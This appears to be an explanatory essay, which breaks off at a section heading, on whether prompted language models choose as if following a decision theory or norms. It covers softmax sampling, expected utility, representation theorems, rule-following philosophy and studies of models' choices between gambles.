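# Do prompted language models act as if they follow a decision theory or a set of norms?

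## How a prompted language model makes a choice

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, list negotiating for a client and advising households on saving among the jobs people now give these models. Such jobs involve choices, which researchers compare with two kinds of principle. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option, given beliefs about the world and the worth of outcomes. A norm set is a collection of rules or standards for what one must, may or must not do, and it need not rank outcomes. A model can behave as if it followed either one, but this does not establish what produces the behaviour.

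### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for". The softmax turns scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

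Most programs then draw a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Before the softmax, the program divides every score by a setting called the temperature (τ). Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 95%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

Now let the prompt end with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B", and let the two scores be a and b. Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of answering A is

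P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^((b − a)/τ))

If A leads by one point, the model answers A 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1. The network's scores are the same in all three cases, so the same model can look undecided or decisive depending on the τ the experimenter chooses. Changing τ does not change which answer is more likely.

A "choice" by a language model is therefore a probability of answering A. Buchanan and Foster point out that the softmax is the same formula that economists use for human choices when they suppose that each option has a fixed worth plus a random shock. Economists have to infer the fixed worth, but researchers can read the corresponding scores directly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network. For closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated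 answers. The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any next-word prediction. By the same algebra, "all" is the option of greatest worth after "So long and thanks for". Buchanan and Foster therefore test separately whether the scores behave like preferences.

Estimating a model's choice probabilities from repeated answers introduces sampling error. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of 23 models and 500 possible states of the world, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) mostly asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Ten answers give only a rough estimate for any single pair of options. A model that has a one-half probability of answering A will give that answer seven or more times in about one of every six sets of ten answers. Pooling many pairs reduces this noise, but a conclusion that depends on one pair needs more repetitions.

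Training determines which answer gets the higher score, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into four stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, preference alignment makes responses that people or another model judged better more probable, and rejected responses less probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

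Written reasoning changes what the choice probability is. The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the network computes the answer, so the probability of A is now an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(A | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(A | prompt and r)

In one run, the model may focus on the danger of ending up with nothing and choose the safe option, while in another it may work out an average and choose the gamble. A researcher then can't read the choice from one set of scores and has to sample whole answers. Buchanan and Foster restricted their models to a single token and compare the result to fast, associative judgement in people rather than to deliberation. Much of the published evidence comes from short answers, and it seems unsafe to assume that findings from one-token answers hold for a model that first reasons for several pages.

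### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the chooser can do, states are facts outside the chooser's control that affect the result, and outcomes are what the chooser ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it. It may rain or not, and the walker ends up dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet.

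When outcomes are sums of money, the expected value of an act is the sum of its payoffs x, each multiplied by its probability p:

EV = Σ p × x

Expected utility replaces each payoff by its worth to the chooser, u(x):

EU = Σ p × u(x)

Here p is the probability of the outcome if the chooser takes the act, a phrase that has different meanings in causal and evidential decision theory. Under expected utility theory, the chooser should take the act for which the second sum is highest.

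Suppose a chooser can have either 40 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 100 dollars. A risk-neutral chooser values money at face value. A risk-averse chooser might value an amount of money at its square root, so the first 50 dollars are worth 7.07 units and the next 50 only 2.93.

| Chooser | Sure 40 dollars | 50% chance of 100 dollars | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, u(x) = x | 40 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 | the gamble |
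| Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | √40 ≈ 6.32 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | the sure 40 |

The risk-averse chooser gives up 10 dollars of expected value and still maximises expected utility. For this chooser, the gamble is worth the same as a sure 25 dollars, since √25 = 5. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has more of them. He concluded that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of 20,000, while a pauper should not.

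A researcher can therefore learn very little from one answer about whether a model maximizes expected utility. A model that takes the sure 40 dollars has not maximized expected value, but some utility function fits that choice, and another would fit the opposite choice. Expected utility theory rules out only combinations of choices. For example, a chooser who prefers more money to less cannot, under the theory, take a sure 40 dollars over the gamble and then take the gamble over a sure 45.

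Expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.6 and that the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Researchers usually measure the differences in utility between outcomes by offering gambles. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. A model's choices can depart from the theory in any of these three parts.

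### Rankings, forced choices and the order of the options

A set of preferences forms a ranking if it is complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, the options can be given numbers that match the preferences if and only if both conditions hold. It also gives the classic argument for transitivity, the money pump. Someone who holds A, and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

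Experimenters mostly collect a model's preferences by forced choice, in which the model must name one of two options and cannot express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". This format nearly guarantees completeness, because if preference is just choice and a choice must be made, completeness holds automatically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a stricter proxy, which is how decisively a model favours the same option when the same pair is presented in different ways.

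A model's choice can change just because the options are listed in a different order, which is called an order effect. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a car or 3,000 dollars. It answered "A" whichever option came first. With 10,000 dollars it took the money in both orders, and with 1,000 dollars the car. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when the prompt requires a choice, so they average the two orders and count such a pair as 50–50. In support, they show that fitted utilities predict choices better after the averaging.

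That reading is plausible for the car, where the answer responds to the amount of money. It is less certain as a general rule, because a strong habit of choosing by position can also hide a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments in which older models chose between texts, notes that a chooser who always takes the first item scores 0.5 whatever the items are. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, its own won 83% of the comparisons in which it picked the same text in both orders, but only 63% of all trials. A 50–50 result after averaging can therefore mean that the model is indifferent or that its preference is too weak to overcome its habit.

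There is also some dispute about whether an option's label or its position biases the model's choice. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the label "A" matters more than being listed first. Swapping two options while keeping "A" on top changes each option's label and position together, so it cancels both biases without distinguishing them.

The size of the position bias now depends on the model and the question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer to four-option exam questions between positions and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for the very large DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step thinking cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 but did not change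 GPT-5.2's, and models trained to reason at length showed almost no gap. But exam questions have right answers, which counteract the bias. In *PerSo* (2026), models judged between two people's attempts at persuasion. Twelve of the 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. It is still necessary to ask each question with the options in both orders, especially when a model rates them nearly equal.

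### How a norm differs from a utility function

Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's text. The one for Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin quote, is 1,700 words long. Under its rules, the model must not give information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and its bullet points should be at least a sentence or two long unless the user wants something else.

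Both rules divide possible answers into those that comply and those that do not, but they do not rank the answers within either group. A utility function compares every pair of outcomes and allows a large enough gain to make up for a loss, whereas a prohibition normally does not allow that trade-off.

One could translate a rule into utilities by giving every compliant answer a 1 and every violation a 0, but this adds a way of handling risk that the rule left out. Given a request with a 1% chance of helping a weapon-maker, a chooser with those utilities would always pick the answer least likely to violate the rule, however useless that answer might be. The rule as written does not settle the case, so somebody has to interpret it. Researchers can also check compliance one answer at a time, whereas they need many comparisons to infer a utility function.

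### Three senses of "prompted"

Experiments on prompted models fall into at least three types. In one type, the researcher asks the model to choose and gives no guidance. For example, Buchanan and Foster ask a model whether it prefers a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary) of 10%, or one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They want to learn what the model prefers by default when the prompt doesn't tell it how to choose.

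Some prompts tell the model which principle to apply, such as maximising expected value or obeying a list of rules. These prompts test whether the model can understand and carry out a rule. A model could apply expected value without a mistake when told to and show no sign of using it otherwise.

In a third kind of experiment, the researcher gives the model a task in which a choice arises along the way. Many models now run as agents, calling other programs to search, buy or edit files. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the mechanism is still token prediction, with actions such as a search command among the tokens the model can generate. The agent has a job to finish, and one way of finishing it may be riskier or break a rule, but nobody asks the agent what it prefers. The setting alone does not put an experiment in this group. Mazeika and colleagues also inserted their A-or-B question after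 long stretches of software code, but they were still asking an unguided question.

Evidence of one kind does not settle the others, because each choice probability is conditional on the whole text given to the model, and nothing in the computation forces the probabilities for different texts to be consistent. Changing a few words can be enough to make them differ. Mazeika and colleagues began the same forced-choice prompt by telling the model that it was a particular politician. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those fitted to its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with those fitted to its answers as Donald Trump.

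## Fitting a principle and being guided by it

A researcher who fits utilities to a model's answers gets numbers that reproduce those answers. Economists have argued since the 1940s over how much such numbers show. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that people facing certain risky decisions "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They added, as Moscati (2023) recounts in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, that it makes no difference whether people say they calculate, or whether psychologists can find any sign of it. In their view, the theory only had to account for the choices.

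An as-if description of a language model likewise claims only that its behaviour matches what following a principle would produce.

However, a good fit does not show what mechanism produced the choices, and many behavioural economists want to know that. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, whom Moscati quotes, hold that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. Expected utility theory alone has two candidate mechanisms. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, the chooser calculates the expected utility of every option and takes the option with the highest. In the version John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the chooser has preferences between gambles and takes the most preferred one. Utility plays no part in this second kind of decision, but the two choosers can make exactly the same choices.

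Moscati thinks that all current models of human decision-making are as-if models, even those that behavioural economists offer as accounts of real mental processes. His reason is that people could not carry out the calculations. This argument seems weaker for language models, because one that writes out its reasoning can do Bernoulli's calculation. Researchers have to find out whether it does so without being asked, and whether its answer then depends on the result.

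### What the representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit expected utility. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. The usual modern version has four conditions. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are what makes preferences a ranking. The other two are:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
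- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with probability p of B and otherwise C is at least as good as one with probability p of A and otherwise C, for every p and every C.

According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, these four axioms come from N. E. Jensen's 1967 work, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 version had no explicit independence condition.

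Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem is that a chooser's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the chooser finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ p(x) × u(x) for L ≥ Σ p(x) × u(x) for M

The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. If u works, so does a × u + b for any positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

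In the proof, the theorist calculates utilities from the chooser's preferences. The theorist gives a bad option the value 0 and a good one the value 1. For any option in between, the theorist finds a lottery between those two that the chooser considers exactly as attractive. The option's utility is the probability of getting the good option in that lottery. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If they consider a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The proof does not require the chooser to contain these utilities or to compute anything with them.

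The conditions do exclude some behaviour. Many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities satisfy both. Together, these preferences violate independence. They are a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

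An absolute prohibition violates continuity. Suppose a model will not accept any chance, however small, of helping a weapon-maker, whatever the benefit. Then no mixture of that outcome with a better one is equal in value to an ordinary safe answer, and no ordinary utility function fits the model's preferences. People often think they hold such absolute preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many would refuse any gamble between losing their life and gaining ten dollars, although they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

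The theorem also assumes preferences over all of the infinitely many possible lotteries. An experiment records a finite number of choices, so it can find a violation of the conditions but can't establish that they hold across all lotteries.

### What the utilities might stand for

A utility function can fit a set of choices without having produced them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is not a human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences, so he goes on protecting someone he now wants to endanger. Because his preferences are the same, the representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities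 as before, but these no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

The same point holds without such a far-fetched case. The undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives six combinations of beliefs, utilities and a rule for combining them, all of which yield identical preferences. One replaces each probability p with 10 to the power p, raises the result to the power of the outcome's utility, and multiplies where expected utility theory adds. For the risk-averse chooser who values money at its square root, the expected utilities of 6.32 for a sure 40 dollars and 5 for the gamble become scores of about 2.1 million and 100,000. The sure 40 dollars still ranks higher, and the two rules always rank options in the same order.

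Another of the six changes the beliefs more drastically. Suppose that someone is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if a coin lands heads and winning it if the coin lands tails. This could mean that they think the coin is fair, or that they think heads has a probability of 80% but value winning on heads only a quarter as much as winning on tails. To infer beliefs from bets, a researcher has to assume that a prize is worth the same whichever way the coin lands.

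There are two broad views of what preferences and utilities are. Economists commonly take the behaviourist view, on which preferring A to B is just choosing A over B, or being disposed to, and utilities just summarise such choices. Most philosophers favour the mentalist view, on which a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause and explain the choice. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist view is better for describing how agents behave, but that advice about how they ought to choose requires the behaviourist view.

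In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the behaviourist reading for description too. People choose by habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If the choices are consistent, she argues, it can make sense to treat the mechanism behind them as a black box. She adds that decision theory needs preferences over very detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning on a day when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. People ordinarily explain a choice by something much simpler, like a desire for coffee.

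On the behaviourist reading, saying that a language model maximises expected utility does not attribute a mind to it, but it also gives little reason to expect the same pattern in a different task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies on behalf of the mentalist that if expected utility fits an agent's choices well, the best explanation is that the agent really has the beliefs and desires the theory ascribes to it. The strength of this reply depends on the other explanations available. For language models, an obvious one is that a model trained on text in which people mostly make sensible bets could reproduce their answers without having any utilities of its own.

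### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The same gap between description and cause exists for rules. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammar books. The books state different rules but allow exactly the same sentences. Both sets of rules therefore fit every boy's speech, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. Quine wrote that fitting is a matter of true description and guiding is a matter of cause and effect. He also required that a speaker guided by a rule know it and be able to state it.

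People who meet one of those two requirements usually meet the other, but a language model can meet one without the other. Almost any current model can state the rule "maximise expected value" because the rule appears often in its training text, so we can't infer from this how it chooses. From here on, we use "guided" only in the causal sense, meaning that something in the model that represents or carries out the principle helps to produce the choice.

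Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one unconscious grammar over another that allows the same sentences. He thought the evidence would have to be some further disposition in the speakers, such as a readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence and not others. Asking speakers which grammar they use would not help, because without a criterion for using one rather than the other, the questioner doesn't know what the question means. Most philosophers think that Chomsky answered him, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, disagrees. Researchers can study open-weight models in a way that Quine didn't consider for people, by changing the internal computation and observing the effect on the output.

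Wilfrid Sellars described a case between merely fitting a rule and being consciously guided by it. His *Some Reflections on Language Games* rejects the idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules, because this leads to a regress in which a child would already need a language to understand the rules. His alternative was pattern-governed behaviour, which he defined in a 1974 paper quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*. Such behaviour shows a pattern, which the speaker need not intend, because training has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it.

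This roughly describes the preference alignment of language models. If a model is polite because training rewarded polite answers, its fit with the norm is not a coincidence. But the training history doesn't settle what the model learned, because judges who reward polite answers may also be rewarding long ones, or ones that agree with the user.

### Many rules for the same choices

Saul Kripke drew a more general problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a person who has never added numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Kripke argued that the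 person's dispositions to answer don't refute the sceptic, because they are finite too, and the sceptic can choose an operation that differs from addition only beyond them.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule the person meant. Researchers who study choices have an easier problem, because they only need to find the cases in which the serious candidate rules imply different choices, not refute every conceivable rule.

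Suppose that a model chooses a 50% chance of 100 dollars over a sure 40. It may have maximised expected value, since 50 is more than 40. It may also have taken the option with the largest prize. Offering a sure 60 instead separates these two rules, and further offers separate others:

| Rule | Sure 40 | Sure 60 | Sure 80 | Sure 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | gamble | sure sum | sure sum | sure sum |
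| Maximise expected utility, u(x) = x² | gamble | gamble | sure sum | sure sum |
| Take the largest prize | gamble | gamble | gamble | sure sum |
| Always gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble |

The second rule describes a chooser who likes risk. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, so this chooser prefers it to a sure 60 (utility 3,600) but not to a sure 80 (utility 6,400).

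Suppose the model's four choices match the top row. They also fit the rule "take any sure sum of 50 dollars or more". To test that rule, the researcher can raise the prize to 200 dollars and offer a sure 60. The gamble then has the higher expected value, 100 dollars to 60, but the cut-off rule selects the sure sum. Another rule, "take the sure sum if it is at least half the prize", agrees with expected value on every 50% gamble, so the researcher has to change the probability to tell them apart. If the choice is between an 80% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 60, the gamble has the higher expected value, but the half-the-prize rule selects the sure sum.

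### Why a good fit can be cheap

The fact that behaviour fits a principle means little if almost any behaviour would. Meacham and Weisberg observe that every option maximises expected utility relative to some probabilities and utilities. They give the questionable case of a driver who goes three miles further to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, though the extra driving costs more than the saving. One can always say that the driver loves a bargain, but then utility is only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

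Small sets of choices are easy to fit with a ranking. Three options make three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose one from each pair. Six of the eight form a consistent ranking, so a chooser who flips a coin passes the transitivity check 75% of the time. The figure is 37.5% with four options and about one in ten million with ten, because a ranking specified by only ten numbers then has to reproduce 45 choices.

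A researcher can undo this discipline by redescribing the outcomes afterwards. Suppose that a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits these choices unless the researcher counts "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, and does the same for B and C. Then there are six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice, so some ranking fits whatever the model picks. Sometimes a finer description is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher John Broome's view that if the context changes how the chooser perceives an option, the description should reflect it. But the researcher needs a reason other than the wish to save the theory. Thoma similarly notes that even on the behaviourist reading, the options have to match what the agent believes or perceives about them.

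Noise terms raise a similar problem. Because a model samples its answers, researchers usually fit a probability of choosing each option. For a 50% chance of 100 dollars against a sure sum S, a model that values money at face value might gamble with probability

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^((S − 50)/s))

where s measures how noisy the choices are. If the model gambles 30% of the time against a sure 60, then s is about 11.8. That single observation can't count against the theory, since s was free to match it. But if s stays the same, the formula predicts 70% gambling against a sure 40 and 7% against a sure 80, and those predictions can fail. If the researcher lets s vary from question to question, only the direction of each preference remains open to refutation.

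So a fit is informative when the researcher fixes the descriptions of the outcomes in advance, keeps the same utilities and noise level across many questions, and compares the result with equally flexible rival rules. Meacham and Weisberg stress the comparison, arguing that "people approximately maximise expected utility" is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction does better. For human choices, they think several do.

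In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) apply the objection to language models. They write that such representations "come cheap" and that the true test is whether the preferences belong to a set of values that carries over to new cases. They examine this by varying the strength of one feature of an option. Carrying over to new cases is a harder standard than fitting old ones, but it also concerns only behaviour.

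### Four tests

These arguments suggest four separate things to ask about a principle and a model. The table applies them to expected value.

| Test | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Fit: does the principle match the recorded choices? | The model nearly always takes the option with the higher expected value, and rival rules match its choices less well | Many choices go the other way, or "take the largest prize" matches just as well |
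| Prediction: does it match new choices? | The match holds for gambles that the researcher did not use in choosing or fitting the rule | The match falls to the level of guessing, or of a simpler rule |
| Response: does behaviour change correctly when beliefs, payoffs or instructions change? | Raising the chance of 100 dollars from 50% to 70% makes the model give up a sure 60 for the gamble, and swapping the order of the options makes no difference | The model keeps the sure 60, or changes its choice when the order changes |
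| Causal role: does the principle help to produce the choice inside the model? | Changing the internal state that represents expected value changes the choice as the calculation would | The researcher can read expected value from the model's internal state, but changing that state leaves the choice as it was |

Prediction and response are easy to confuse. Testing a principle's predictions on new gambles of the same kind as the old ones may not distinguish it from its rivals, just as the 50% gambles above did not. To test response, the researcher changes one ingredient and works out beforehand what the principle requires, which is possible even when the utilities are unknown. For example, a chooser who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less must never find a gamble less attractive because the chance of its better prize is higher.

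The tests apply to norms as well. Suppose a system prompt forbids a shopping assistant to quote prices, and the assistant never quotes one. The rule fits the assistant's behavior and may predict the next hundred conversations. If the developer deletes the rule and the assistant still quotes no prices, the rule in the prompt was not what prevented it. If the assistant begins to quote them, the rule made a difference. The assistant then passes the response test, but it could have either applied the rule as written or reacted to the word "prices". Rewording the rule or examining the model's internals might settle which.

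A model can pass a later test and do badly on an earlier one. For example, it might calculate expected values and choose based on them, but make so many arithmetic mistakes that the principle fits its answers poorly. A model could also pass the first three tests over a wide range of gambles by using a collection of shortcuts, without representing expected value internally.

How many tests a principle has to pass depends on the claim. Summarising past behaviour requires only the first. Predicting how a company's purchasing agent will act next month also requires the second and third. Behaviourists about preference need no further test, and neither do interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires to any system whose behaviour those attributions predict well enough. Only the claim that the principle produces the behaviour requires the fourth, and passing it still does not answer Kripke's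 sceptic, who can reinterpret a mechanism as easily as a list of sums.

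## Choices between gambles

When a prompt states every probability and payoff, a researcher does not have to guess what the model believes about the options, so gambles are the simplest setting for testing whether a model chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. Tests of this kind go back to GPT-3.5, whose spending choices in 2023 were largely but not perfectly consistent, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recounts. Newer models behave quite differently.

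### The Allais pair in numbers

Allais's paradox, described above with prizes of 2,500 and 2,400 dollars, makes a good first test because it doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function. Scaled down to 100 and 96 dollars, it consists of these two questions:

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | 96 dollars for certain | 33% chance of 100, 66% chance of 96, 1% chance of nothing |
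| Low chances | 34% chance of 96 | 33% chance of 100 |

Both options in the high-chance question contain a 66% chance of 96 dollars. Replacing it with a 66% chance of nothing gives the low-chance question, and because both options share this part, it doesn't affect which is better. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the safer option has the higher expected utility in either question exactly when 0.34 × u(96) > 0.33 × u(100). Apart from exact ties, an expected-utility maximiser therefore chooses the safer option in both questions or in neither. For a risk-neutral chooser, u(96)/u(100) is 0.96, which is below the threshold of 0.33/0.34 ≈ 0.971, so they choose the riskier option both times. For a chooser who values money at its square root, the ratio is 0.980, so they choose the safer option both times. No utility function can produce the common human pattern of choosing the safer option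 in the high-chance question and the riskier one in the low-chance question, or the reverse.

Models sample their answers, so the test has to allow for randomness. A model that chose at random would give a forbidden pair of answers half the time. The gap in expected utility between the safer and riskier options is the same in both questions, 0.34 × u(96) − 0.33 × u(100). If the noise level is also the same, the softmax formula implies that the model will choose the safer option equally often in both. A model that takes the sure 96 in 90% of runs but the 34% chance of 96 in only 40% does not fit any utility function with constant noise.

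There is little direct evidence on how current models choose between gambles. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2026 study that found widespread violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and substantially fewer when models spent more tokens on reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test of independence in which researchers mix each of two lotteries with a third and check whether the model's preference reverses. But the prompt tells the model to maximise money, so the test doesn't show how the model chooses by default.

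Models do seem to pass a weaker test, which is whether their choices respect stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it offers at least as good a chance of getting that much or more, and for some amounts a better chance. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money must choose the dominant option over the other. In the portfolio experiments of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, all the models respected dominance.

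### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The first pair is the low-chance Allais question, but the study did not include the matching high-chance question.

| Pair | Expected values | Risk-neutral choice | Choice if u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 or 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 |
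| 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain |
| 10% chance of 7 or 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 20% chance of 4 | 20% chance of 4 |

Six of the 20 models were intermediate training versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, and in both orders. Ge and colleagues ran every prompt ten times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those of a risk-neutral chooser they call *economicus*.

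The models fell into two groups. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of *economicus*. The correlations were below 0.5 for the second group, which consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither group closely resembled people, and the highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of *economicus*, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

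Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models. The conversational models clearly failed to behave like expected-utility maximisers, because a gamble's expected utility doesn't depend on where it is listed.

The other comparisons are harder to interpret. As the table shows, a consistent chooser with square-root utility disagrees with *economicus* on two of the three pairs, so distance from *economicus* doesn't measure inconsistency. The framing test can also count a consistent chooser as inconsistent. Ge and colleagues turned every prize into a loss of the same size and counted a model as consistent if its choice reversed. Conversational models did poorly on this measure, worse than people. But expected utility theory allows a risk-averse chooser to prefer a sure gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of gaining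 5,000, and also a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience, and the researchers call the equivalent difference in models the description–history gap. With lists, every leading model moved away from *economicus* and towards the human pattern, while people chose more like *economicus*. The models' shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Open reasoning models also shifted a lot. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the lists did not explain the shift.

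Asking for an explanation changed choices too. Most models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. The prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not separate answers that gave the letter first from those that gave the explanation first, so some explanations may have come too late to inform the choice.

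They suggest that training in mathematical reasoning separates the reasoning models from the conversational ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, behaves like a conversational model, while the mathematical model in the same family behaves like a reasoning model. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and later training stages had no systematic effect. The developers had built the 7B conversational version from the reasoning version at that stage, so further training may have made its choices less regular. Reasoning models also usually write out their working before they answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether mathematical training teaches a model to choose by expected value or just lets it calculate first.

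### Fitted curves

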